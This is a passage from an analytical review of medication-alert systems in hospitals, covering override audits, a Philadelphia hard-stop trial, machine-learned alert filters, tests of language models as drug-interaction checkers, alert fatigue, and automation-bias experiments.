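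Edrees and colleagues then looked for harm in the 423 cases they reviewed where the patient received the drug after an override. In 29 of them, the patient had an adverse drug event, meaning an injury from a medicine. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. If the overrides caused all of that difference, correcting about 20 inappropriate ones would prevent one injury. The overrides may not explain all of it, because the patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately may have been sicker to begin with.

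Reviewers found no injury after more than nine in ten inappropriate overrides. A doctor who dismisses a valid warning will therefore usually see nothing go wrong, which helps explain why prescribers can go on making the same mistake. Some injuries also followed overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate, nine of the 29 by a rough calculation.

The gap was wider in an intensive care study covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. There were 11.4 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. However, most of the events in that study were only possibly due to the drug, and they included abnormal heart tracings as well as symptoms.

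### The trial that blocked the order

If prescribers wrongly override nearly all the most serious warnings, the obvious remedy is to prevent those overrides. Researchers in Philadelphia tested this in 2006 and 2007 with warnings about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how the trial worked in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

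The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered either drug for a patient already on the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and the software then blocked the order. The researchers called this a "nearly hard" stop because prescribers could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the software showed no alert, and a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk, which was the usual practice.

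An alert was successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control group orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so even a block can become less effective over time.

The ten-minute limit probably makes the block look more effective, compared with usual practice, than it was. A pharmacist's phone call might well come later than that, and any order it changed would still count as a failure for usual practice. The trial also did not establish how many cases of bleeding the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the block's benefits may not have outweighed its harms.

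The block delayed or prevented necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients it affected. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine said none of the four came to harm. The hospitals' ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert, but it stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months.

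Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. An audit like the one by Edrees and colleagues can show which pairs suit a hard stop. Their highest-severity group does, because only one in 193 overrides was appropriate. It produced about 221 alerts in a year, or roughly four a week, so a pharmacist could take a call about each one. A pair that doctors are right to combine a third of the time should not have a hard stop, even if the database rates it as dangerous.

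### Using a model to hide alerts

Blocking deals with only a few dangerous drug pairs and leaves thousands of minor warnings in place. One way to reduce these warnings is to train a model to predict which ones the prescriber will ignore, and then hide those.

Liu and colleagues tested such a filter in a 2022 study included in Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*. They used 3.5 million medication alerts of all kinds, including interaction warnings, from one university medical center in 2019. They trained the model on 60% of the alerts and used the rest to adjust and test it. The model estimated how likely the user was to act on each alert. They set the threshold to keep 99% of the alerts that users had acted on (a sensitivity of 0.99). At that threshold, the filter cut the number of alerts by 54.1% and had a precision (PPV)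 of 0.192.

For every 1,000 alerts, that works out as follows:

| | User acted on it | User ignored it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still shown | 88 | 371 | 459 |
| Hidden | 1 | 540 | 541 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

By this definition, the share of alerts worth showing rises from about 9% to 19%, but users would still ignore about four in five of the remaining alerts.

At a center with 3.5 million alerts a year, a filter that loses one useful alert in 1,000 would lose about 3,100 a year, or eight or nine a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the lost alerts are, since they could be minor ones, such as reminders about calcium tablets, or important ones, such as warnings about bleeding. A sensitivity of 99% doesn't measure this.

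The definition of a relevant alert is the bigger problem. An alert counts as relevant if the user acted on it, whether or not the user was right. At the center Edrees and colleagues studied, prescribers overrode 87% of the highest-severity warnings, almost always wrongly. A filter trained on those responses would learn to hide these warnings. Its measured sensitivity could still be 99%, because the test would use the same mistaken responses as its standard. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* raises the same objection and adds that a filter trained at one organization may not work at another.

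A hospital that wants such a filter can limit the harm by having the software always show warnings for the most dangerous drug pairs. It can also have pharmacists review a random sample of hidden alerts. Reviewing 500 a month would be a modest job, and the hospital would learn what the filter was hiding, which it cannot learn from override data.

There is little evidence from live use. Of the ten studies of AI for medication alerts that Graafsma and colleagues found up to May 2023, only two put the alerts into hospital practice, and none tested a model at another institution. More recent reports of live use describe a different kind of machine-learned system, which generates its own warnings about unusual prescriptions.

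MedGuard, one of these systems, looks for prescriptions that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it produced alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. That rate is far higher than for most interaction alerts, but doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription.

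Another is MedAware, which Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that it generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second figure is presumably per alert. If so, MedAware led to only about 8% as many changes in total, because it raised so few alerts. It would then be useful alongside a rule-based checker but could not replace one.

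None of these results shows what happens to patients when a hospital hides interaction warnings that a model predicts doctors will ignore. A hospital that installs such a filter should treat it as an experiment and keep some wards without it for comparison.

### Language models as interaction checkers

Recent tests of language models against standard databases have found both false warnings and missed interactions.

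The false warnings are clearest in Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*. They gave the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients in Turkey. They asked it to report only interactions serious enough for grade D or X, and compared its answers with UpToDate's interaction checker, which uses the same letters as Lexicomp.

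| UpToDate's grade for the pair | Warnings from ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|
| D or X | 80 |
| C (monitor) | 262 |
| B (no action needed) | 35 |
| No interaction | 349 |
| Total | 726 |

Only 11% of the warnings concerned interactions also rated serious in UpToDate. Nearly half concerned drug pairs for which UpToDate listed no interaction. A few of those may be real, since databases leave out different pairs, but UpToDate is unlikely to omit hundreds of major interactions in 101 patients. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions graded D in UpToDate.

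The study's sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% measure how well the model distinguished grade D from grade X in patients who had at least one interaction of either grade, not how well it detected interactions. Some of the paper's other figures conflict. It reports that the typical patient had no interactions in UpToDate, but also that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one. The excess of false warnings is large enough that some errors in the counts would not eliminate it, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

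In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined missed interactions and consistency more closely. They tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B on 750 cases. The models correctly identified which of two drugs interacted with a third 82% to 87% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to between 69% and 80% when they had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. The models missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that patients should never take together. Hospital patients often take more than six drugs, which would make the task harder.

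The models were also inconsistent. The researchers put each question to a model nine times and scored how reliably it repeated a correct answer. Scores ranged from 74% to 94% in the task with three drugs, but from 31% to 43% when the models had to judge whether a stated severity grade for two drugs was correct. A conventional lookup gives the same answer every time unless someone changes the database.

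These three models were small or already dated when the study appeared, and current ones would probably do much better. ChatGPT-5 has also had stronger successors. A buyer should therefore ignore the scores but reuse the tests, adding plenty of patients whose drugs do not interact. Every drug list in the study by Blotske and colleagues contained an interaction, so the study could not measure how often a model raises a false alarm about a safe list.

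A model with access to reference material can still tend to overwarn. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) tested ClinicalKey AI, a commercial product that searches medical literature before it answers, on 280 known interactions. ClinicalKey AI advised against the combination in 174 cases, compared with 110 for Lexidrug, a database that pharmacists use. It advised changing the treatment, for example by lowering a dose, in 32 cases, compared with 108 for Lexidrug. For some cancer drugs that need stomach acid to be absorbed well, ClinicalKey AI often recommended stopping acid-reducing medicine altogether, which could leave the patient with painful symptoms that a milder change might avoid.

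ClinicalKey AI also labeled the evidence as high-quality for 85% of the pairs, against 23.5% in Lexidrug. This could be more misleading than the severity grades, because pharmacists are less likely to check a claim labeled as strongly supported. ClinicalKey AI did name alternative drugs for more pairs (278, against 150 in Lexidrug), but the researchers did not check whether those alternatives were safe. They recommend using such a product to answer clinicians' questions, not to interrupt orders, which seems right given how often ClinicalKey AI labels a pair "avoid".

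All three tests asked models to do what a lookup already does well. Blotske and colleagues note that standard software is perfect at finding the interactions in its own database. The models received drug names but no notes or test results, so they could not use the information that a lookup leaves out. A more useful product might let the database find the interacting pair and have a language model search the record for a recent INR, a reduced warfarin dose or a test already booked. The first patient's warning could then become a note that doesn't interrupt the doctor, while the second patient's doctor would see what was missing. Such a product would need its own trial, because a model that wrongly reported a booked test could suppress an important warning.

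The tests also leave out the person who has to approve the result. Pharmacists checked the cases in the study by Blotske and colleagues, and a pharmacist helped verify the drug lists in the study from Turkey, but no pharmacist in either study decided which of the model's warnings to act on. The experiment by Ong and colleagues comes closest because pharmacists worked with a language model, but it covered prescribing errors in general. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of ChatGPT-5's 726 warnings would need about 12 hours to find the 80 that UpToDate also rated serious. The pharmacist would still miss the 25 serious interactions that ChatGPT-5 didn't flag, unless they also ran the ordinary checker.

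## Keeping alerts from being ignored

Prescribers override most drug interaction alerts, and staff at one health system left most of the Epic model's sepsis alerts unacknowledged. Hospitals tend to attribute this to alert fatigue and switch some alerts off. But override rates don't show why staff ignore alerts, and switching some off may not help if the reason isn't fatigue.

### What an override rate leaves out

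Alert fatigue still has no agreed measure. The 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined mostly reported how many alerts fired and how often clinicians overrode or accepted them. Only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Without that information, an override rate is hard to interpret. If nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides only the irrelevant ones will override 90% of alerts, and a doctor who dismisses them all unread will override 100%.

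Comparing override rates across types of alert can help show whether fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues reason that fatigued clinicians would override all types at similar rates, since people who have stopped reading alerts can't tell them apart. In one study they cite, override rates varied significantly by type. Drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though other alerts were overridden more often. Those prescribers may have underestimated the risk of interactions in particular, in which case showing the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer warnings.

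Ray and colleagues propose a measure under which a hospital would look for a sustained fall in appropriate responses after allowing for other causes. Suppose pharmacists review 200 randomly chosen interaction alerts each month, and 40 of them call for a change to the order.

| | Baseline | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber made a needed change (of 40) | 32 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
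| Prescriber rightly overrode the alert (of 160) | 150 | 154 | 156 | 154 |
| Override rate | 79% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Appropriate responses to all alerts | 91% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Appropriate responses to the 40 that needed a change | 80% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

Prescribers now miss half of the alerts that need a change, up from a fifth, but the overall rate of appropriate responses falls by only four percentage points, which a committee could easily dismiss as noise. The drop is small because most alerts need no change, so a prescriber who dismissed every alert would still score 80%. A hospital that adopts this measure should report the alerts that needed a change separately.

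Even when clinicians respond less to alerts for months, fatigue may not be the cause. Wang (2026) studied outpatient prescribing at a Chinese hospital that changed the default settings in its ordering software, in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*. The software pre-filled low doses and moved the recommended route, such as by mouth or by injection, to the top of the menu. Dose errors immediately fell by 39% and route errors by 46%. Route errors then rose by about 5% a month relative to their earlier trend, as if the effect were wearing off, but this change in trend was no longer statistically significant after Wang adjusted for the time of year. A hospital that measures its baseline in a quiet summer could similarly mistake a seasonal drop in responses to alerts for fatigue the following winter, so it should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

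The baseline has to come from a time before alert fatigue set in. A hospital that has run the same interaction checker for ten years no longer has such a baseline. It could instead use how newly hired doctors respond to alerts in their first weeks, although they may respond badly because they are inexperienced.

### Overwork, habit or good judgment

Clinicians may ignore alerts because they have too much to do, because repetition has dulled their attention, or because they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong. Each cause would produce a different pattern of ignored alerts and need a different remedy.

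| Explanation | When responses should be worst | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work | On busy shifts, for every kind of alert | Less work, or someone else to handle the alerts |
| Desensitization | After many repeats of the same alert, even on quiet shifts | Fewer repeats |
| Distrust | For the kinds of alert that are most often wrong | More accurate alerts |

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One doctor felt fatigued only in waves, when tasks had piled up. Another said that after an alert had popped up 20 times in a day, "you just stop paying attention to it", whatever its color. Some had seen so many irrelevant alerts that they had become suspicious of alerts in general.

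The doctors minded a large number of alerts mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived together. They often didn't mind frequent alerts about something they felt personally responsible for, even when they dismissed most of them. One was "always very grateful" for alerts about discharge medications because a mistake could be disastrous.

Some alerts were tiring to read. Long text and jargon took effort to understand, and allergy and interaction warnings could look so alike that doctors needed time to tell them apart. Some doctors eventually gave up and clicked through. Others had learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it. A doctor in the first week of a job can therefore ignore an alert out of copied habit, even if they aren't overworked or desensitized and can't judge well whether the alert is accurate.

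These interviews are better for identifying causes than for measuring how much each one matters. The doctors volunteered, they all worked in cities, and nobody compared their accounts with records of what they had clicked. The doctors also couldn't report alerts they had never noticed.

Records of clinicians' responses give some idea of the main reason alerts are ignored. Clinicians responded less well to TREWS alerts at night and after a day of many alerts, which suggests overwork. But they responded more promptly if they had recently dealt with another alert, the opposite of what we would expect from desensitization. In the Philadelphia trial, the order block lost some of its effect over several months, which fits desensitization better, although prescribers may also have learned to get around it.

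When a tool's alerts are wrong eight or nine times in ten, clinicians most likely ignore them because they distrust the tool. Hospitals should be especially slow to call this fatigue, since rest or training won't make the alerts more accurate.

### Why doctors stopped opening SHAKED

Doctors may also stop using a tool that gives good advice. A busy emergency department spent four weeks testing SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main figures.

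The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

If the effect stayed constant throughout a shift, a doctor who had a 60% chance of opening SHAKED for a patient at the start would have a 52% chance after one hour, 29% after four and 10% after eight.

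Yesil attributes the disengagement to shift fatigue, but this can't easily explain why use fell from week to week. Doctors started each shift at hour zero in the fourth week, as in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the tool rarely told them anything new. Even appropriate advice is useless to a doctor who already planned to do the same thing. Tiredness may not fully explain the hourly decline either, because doctors near the end of a shift may be finishing with existing patients instead of assessing new ones.

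Doctors still used the tool in some cases. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they opened it when they expected it to help.

SHAKED had no measurable effect on length of stay, which was 4.9 hours in both units. The consultation cycle was 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Low use would have diluted any benefit, so the study is weak evidence of what SHAKED could achieve if doctors kept opening it. The study is also weak evidence of safety. If half the patients were in the unit with the tool and doctors opened it for half of those, about 280 patients were exposed to its advice. The study found no adverse events, but with so few patients the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

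### Disuse and dismissal

Doctors had to choose to open SHAKED, and they did so less and less often. This was not alert fatigue in the usual sense, because they were not getting large numbers of warnings.

Software can record the click that closes an interruptive alert, but a doctor can ignore an optional tool without doing anything, which may leave no record. A hospital that looks only at responses could find that doctors accept 95% of an optional tool's suggestions and miss that they open it for one patient in ten. It needs to count both the patients the tool could have helped and the patients for whom somebody opened it.

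Another problem with optional tools is that doctors open them when a case seems difficult, but the most dangerous mistakes often happen when a case seems easy. A doctor who forgets that the 74-year-old takes warfarin and orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole has no reason to ask a chatbot about interactions. An interruptive alert would reach that doctor, but it would also reach every doctor who had already considered the interaction, which leads to alert fatigue.

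Clinicians may keep using optional tools if the tools save them work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its record system. Clinicians used it mostly to summarize records, find information and draft notes, tasks they already had to do. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital made it available to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly.

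Yuksel presents this as sustained use, which it is compared with SHAKED, but the pilot physicians averaged 17 conversations each in a month, while later users averaged about three. Enthusiasts probably joined the pilot first, so a hospital should not use a pilot's figures to predict how much everyone else will use a tool.

### Whether fewer alerts get more attention

The most popular remedy for alert fatigue is to remove the least useful alerts so that clinicians will take the rest more seriously. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) tested this at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. In January 2014, the hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. The study compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

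The share of medication orders that set off at least one alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance, which meant erasing the order, rose from 5.3% to 7.4% of those orders. Because one order could set off several alerts at once, the researchers also looked separately at orders with a single alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
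| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but prescribers may not have paid them any more attention. The number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175. If prescribers had also accepted 175 severe alerts before the change, the other 223 acceptances would have been among roughly 14,800 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing those intermediate alerts would raise the overall rate even if nobody behaved differently. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate severe and intermediate alerts in the earlier period.

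The duplicate and allergy alerts are a fairer test of whether too many interaction warnings were wearing prescribers out, because the rules for these alerts didn't change. After most of the interaction warnings were removed, prescribers accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. If the warnings had been wearing them out, both shares should have risen. Knight and colleagues cite two other studies in which hospitals cut alerts and acceptance did not change.

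This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that any reduction in alerts increases attention to the rest, but it doesn't show that removing alerts can never work. The duplicate alert fired even for drugs that staff commonly reorder more than once a day, and it made up 77% of single alerts after the change, so prescribers still had plenty of practice at clicking through. All the alerts also appeared in the same window, font and color, so prescribers could not tell at a glance that the interaction warnings had become more serious.

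A hospital that wants to test the theory should start with the alert that fires most often for no good reason, then check whether responses to the other alerts improve. It should count a higher acceptance rate as success only if it compares the same alerts before and after.

### Rewriting the rules behind an alert

Switching off a whole grade of alerts removes good ones along with bad ones. A hospital can instead add exceptions to each alert's rule, but someone has to find them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported in 2024 that Siru Liu and colleagues had used machine learning to do this. They trained a model on two years of responses to nearly 3 million alerts to predict which ones users would dismiss, then turned its predictions into readable rules. One was that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care.

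The method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Together, these 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of the alerts, or roughly 380 a day.

Unlike a filter that hides individual alerts it predicts prescribers will ignore, this approach lets a committee review the reason for hiding alerts. The committee can read the hospice rule, see why it makes sense and approve it once. It could reject a rule that hid kidney warnings from surgeons on the grounds that surgeons dismiss them. The method also pointed to problems in staffing, training and workflow that were causing dismissals and that changing the alert would not fix.

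Only about one suggestion in 18 was among the 96, so the committee would have to read many others to find them. Because the study used old alerts, it shows how many the new rules would have removed, but not whether staff would have paid more attention to the rest or whether any patient would have missed a useful warning. Liu's group was considering a multi-site study of the effects on patients.

Another way to make an alert more selective is to show it only to the clinicians who need it. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?* describes a randomized trial at UCLA Health of an alert warning doctors that antipsychotic drugs raise the risk of death in patients with dementia. If a doctor went ahead anyway, the software defaulted to a lower dose for a shorter time. Among 146 clinicians and 139 patients, the alert did not significantly reduce prescribing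 overall, but it worked better the more a clinician usually prescribed these drugs.

Catherine Sarkisian, who led the study, suggests sending such alerts only to heavy prescribers. This is a sensible next experiment, but the trial had only about one patient per clinician, which was too few to establish whether targeting would work. Some doctors also prescribe more of these drugs because they see the most severely ill patients.

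### Sending alerts to someone whose job is to answer them

A hospital can send alerts to other staff if clinicians are too busy to answer them. RWJBarnabas Health, for example, sent deterioration alerts directly to its rapid response teams, as part of a wider program that Xi links to fewer deaths.

A dedicated reviewer can also filter alerts before they reach the ward. In an invented example, a sepsis tool raises 100 alerts a day across a hospital, and 12 are correct. A nurse spends four minutes reviewing each alert and passes on 25, including 11 of the correct ones. Ward staff then get a quarter as many alerts, and 44% are correct instead of 12%. This change would be attractive, particularly to wards that have stopped trusting the tool.

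Reviewing the alerts takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is most of one person's job, and the alerts won't all arrive during one shift. The reviewer also sees the 88 wrong alerts a day that tired out the ward staff. These may be less tiring for someone who isn't caring for another patient at the time, but fatigue in a single reviewer would affect every ward at once. In the example, the reviewer also stops one correct alert, so the ward never sees it.

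An alert should go to one named person on each shift. The doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed tended to give low priority to alerts that software sent to a whole team, because "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Adding recipients to an ignored alert may therefore make doctors more likely to ignore it.

### Saying what to do

Many alerts name a problem but leave the clinician to work out the details. At Bayview, the interaction alert gave only the categories of the two drugs, and prescribers had to click "Details" to see which drugs were involved and how serious the interaction was. One of the Australian doctors paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, whatever they looked like.

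For the 74-year-old, a better alert might read "Bleeding risk with warfarin. Last INR 3.4, three weeks ago." Two buttons below it could let the doctor change the antibiotic or order an INR test for day 3. The doctor could read the alert in a few seconds and act on it without leaving the screen.

The best evidence for alerts like this comes from heart failure, where many patients don't get drugs that would help them. The American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022) summarizes a trial that randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see an alert during outpatient visits. The alert was tailored to the patient and gave specific treatment guidance. Patients whose clinicians saw it were more likely to start recommended drugs.

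In a second trial, at more than 60 cardiology clinics in 2022, researchers tested two automated tools that prompted cardiologists to prescribe one type of heart failure drug. One tool, a banner in the corner of the patient's record, at least doubled prescribing, according to EHRIntelligence. The banner didn't interrupt the cardiologists' work, so an alert can be effective without interrupting.

These successes may not carry over to a hospital ward. In Healio's *EHR alerts boosted prescription of guideline-recommended heart failure therapies* (2022), an investigator on the first trial says that 79% of clinicians found the alert helpful, but that it was the only alert in the outpatient clinics. A doctor on a ward might see the same alert after a dozen others. The heart failure alerts also recommended therapies that most of the patients needed, while most interaction alerts warn of harm that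 probably won't happen.

Alerts in outpatient care can fail too. In a Stockholm trial, alerts about chronic kidney disease did not lead primary care doctors to do more screening, retesting, treatment or referral. *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action* (Créon, 2026) suggests alert fatigue and interface design as possible reasons. Either could be right, but it is too easy to blame fatigue whenever an alert doesn't work, so that explanation needs evidence.

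A hospital can sometimes replace an alert with a default. The defaults that Wang studied reduced errors without interrupting anyone. Defaults suit decisions where one choice is right for most patients, but a pre-filled low dose will be too low for some, and a busy doctor may leave it unchanged.

### What a removed alert may cost

When a hospital removes, softens or reroutes an alert, it risks an injury that the alert would have prevented. Committees often discuss this risk in general terms, but the Bayview figures allow a rough estimate.

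After the hospital removed the intermediate alerts, 22,669 fewer orders set off an alert over five months, and prescribers erased 365 fewer orders in response to alerts. That is about 62 fewer interruptions for each order that was no longer erased. If an interruption takes ten seconds, which is a guess, the change saved about 63 hours in total among more than 900 people who placed orders.

Knight and colleagues did not measure injuries, so we don't know how many of those 365 orders would have hurt someone. They also could not tell whether prescribers had erased an order only to place it again. If correcting about 20 inappropriate overrides prevents one injury, as the study by Edrees and colleagues suggests, 365 lost corrections would mean about 18 injuries. The true number is probably much lower, because intermediate interactions are less dangerous and some of the erased orders were probably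 harmless. But 63 hours is a small benefit compared with even a few injuries. The case for removing the alerts depends mainly on whether prescribers pay more attention to the remaining ones, and there was little sign of that at Bayview.

Counting only erased orders also misses alerts that prompted a doctor to monitor the patient more closely. Nor do severity grades reliably show which alerts are safe to remove. Knight and colleagues cite a study of drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Limiting alerts to the drugs most clearly linked to that rhythm would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk, and the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate.

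Making an alert quieter is less drastic than removing it, but it also has a downside. *Transitioning a Fall Risk Care Plan Interruptive Alert to In-Line Support* describes a hospital that moved a reminder about patients at risk of falling from a pop-up to a display in the record. Nurses then responded to fewer alerts and created fewer care plans. They also dismissed far fewer alerts, which would look like a success on most dashboards.

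Before removing an alert, a hospital should review the orders that clinicians changed because of it. At Bayview, prescribers erased about 400 orders after a lone interaction alert in the five months before the change. A pharmacist could have read a sample of these orders in a few days and told the committee whether the errors in them were trivial or serious enough to put patients in intensive care.

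## Keeping clinicians from approving wrong advice

Some of the tool's advice will be wrong, and clinician sign-off is supposed to stop it before it reaches the patient. How well this works depends on how often clinicians correct the tool's mistakes and how often they reject advice that was right.

### When approval makes a tool less accurate

For a yes-or-no decision, the two rates combine like this:

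Combined accuracy = (tool's accuracy × share of right advice accepted) + (tool's error rate × share of wrong advice corrected)

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and clinicians accept 97% of its right advice. If they correct 40% of its errors, the combined accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 91.3%. If they correct only 10%, it is 88.3%, which is lower than the 90% the hospital would get by following the tool every time.

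When the tool is right in 90 of every 100 cases, clinicians who reject 3% of its right advice spoil 2.7 decisions. To make up for this, they have to correct 2.7 of the 10 wrong recommendations, or 27%. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the tool's accuracy if clinicians still accept 97% of right advice.

| Tool's accuracy | Share of errors clinicians must correct to break even |
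|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 99% | Impossible |

The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for review to improve on it. If clinicians reject 3% of the right advice, they have to catch more than half of a 95% accurate tool's errors to make up for it, although only one in 20 decisions involves an error. With a 99% accurate tool, even catching every error would not make up for it. A hospital therefore can't assume that approval makes a good tool more accurate. It may still want a clinician's approval, because this calculation counts all errors as equally serious and they rarely are.

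### Trained doctors and planted errors

Hospitals rarely know how much wrong advice their staff correct, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

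Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average covers all six cases, including three without errors. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, scores in the other three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

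Participants were randomly assigned to receive the wrong advice, so the trial is good evidence that it made their reasoning worse. The trial can't show how much harm such advice does in practice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, a terrible rate for a real product. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch because clinicians would have stopped expecting errors.

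Written cases also differ from real patients. They contain all the facts a doctor will get, so the doctor can't go back to the bedside and notice that the patient looks gray. Doctors may be less careful because a wrong answer hurts no one, though they also have no other patients waiting.

Researchers also choose where to plant errors, while a real tool probably makes most of its mistakes on cases that doctors find hard too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some.

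When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. These rates suggest that about seven in ten of the matching errors would have happened without the suggestion. The remainder may be due to chance, because the difference was not statistically significant. An audit that attributes every approved error to automation bias will therefore overstate the problem.

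The assistant also helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although the doctors without it had no reference material either. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

People also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

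### Missing and false prescribing alerts

The best-known experiment on prescribing, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients each. Every patient's drug list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for a third of the patients and warned about the dangerous drug for another third. For the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

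| | No alerts | Correct alert | Wrong alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions, but students who got wrong alerts did worse than students who got none. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the software would have had to be right in two-thirds of scenarios to prevent as many mistakes as it caused.

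The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. In one set of scenarios, the software interrupted students while they were viewing the reference, so the researchers could tell who had opened it. When the alert was wrong, 116 of 120 students had opened the reference, but 59% of them still left out the safe drug. They may have looked up a different drug, or read the right page without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing".

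The experiment probably overstates the effect of a missing alert, because every scenario with a missing alert also had a false alert. A student who had just removed the drug named in the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking.

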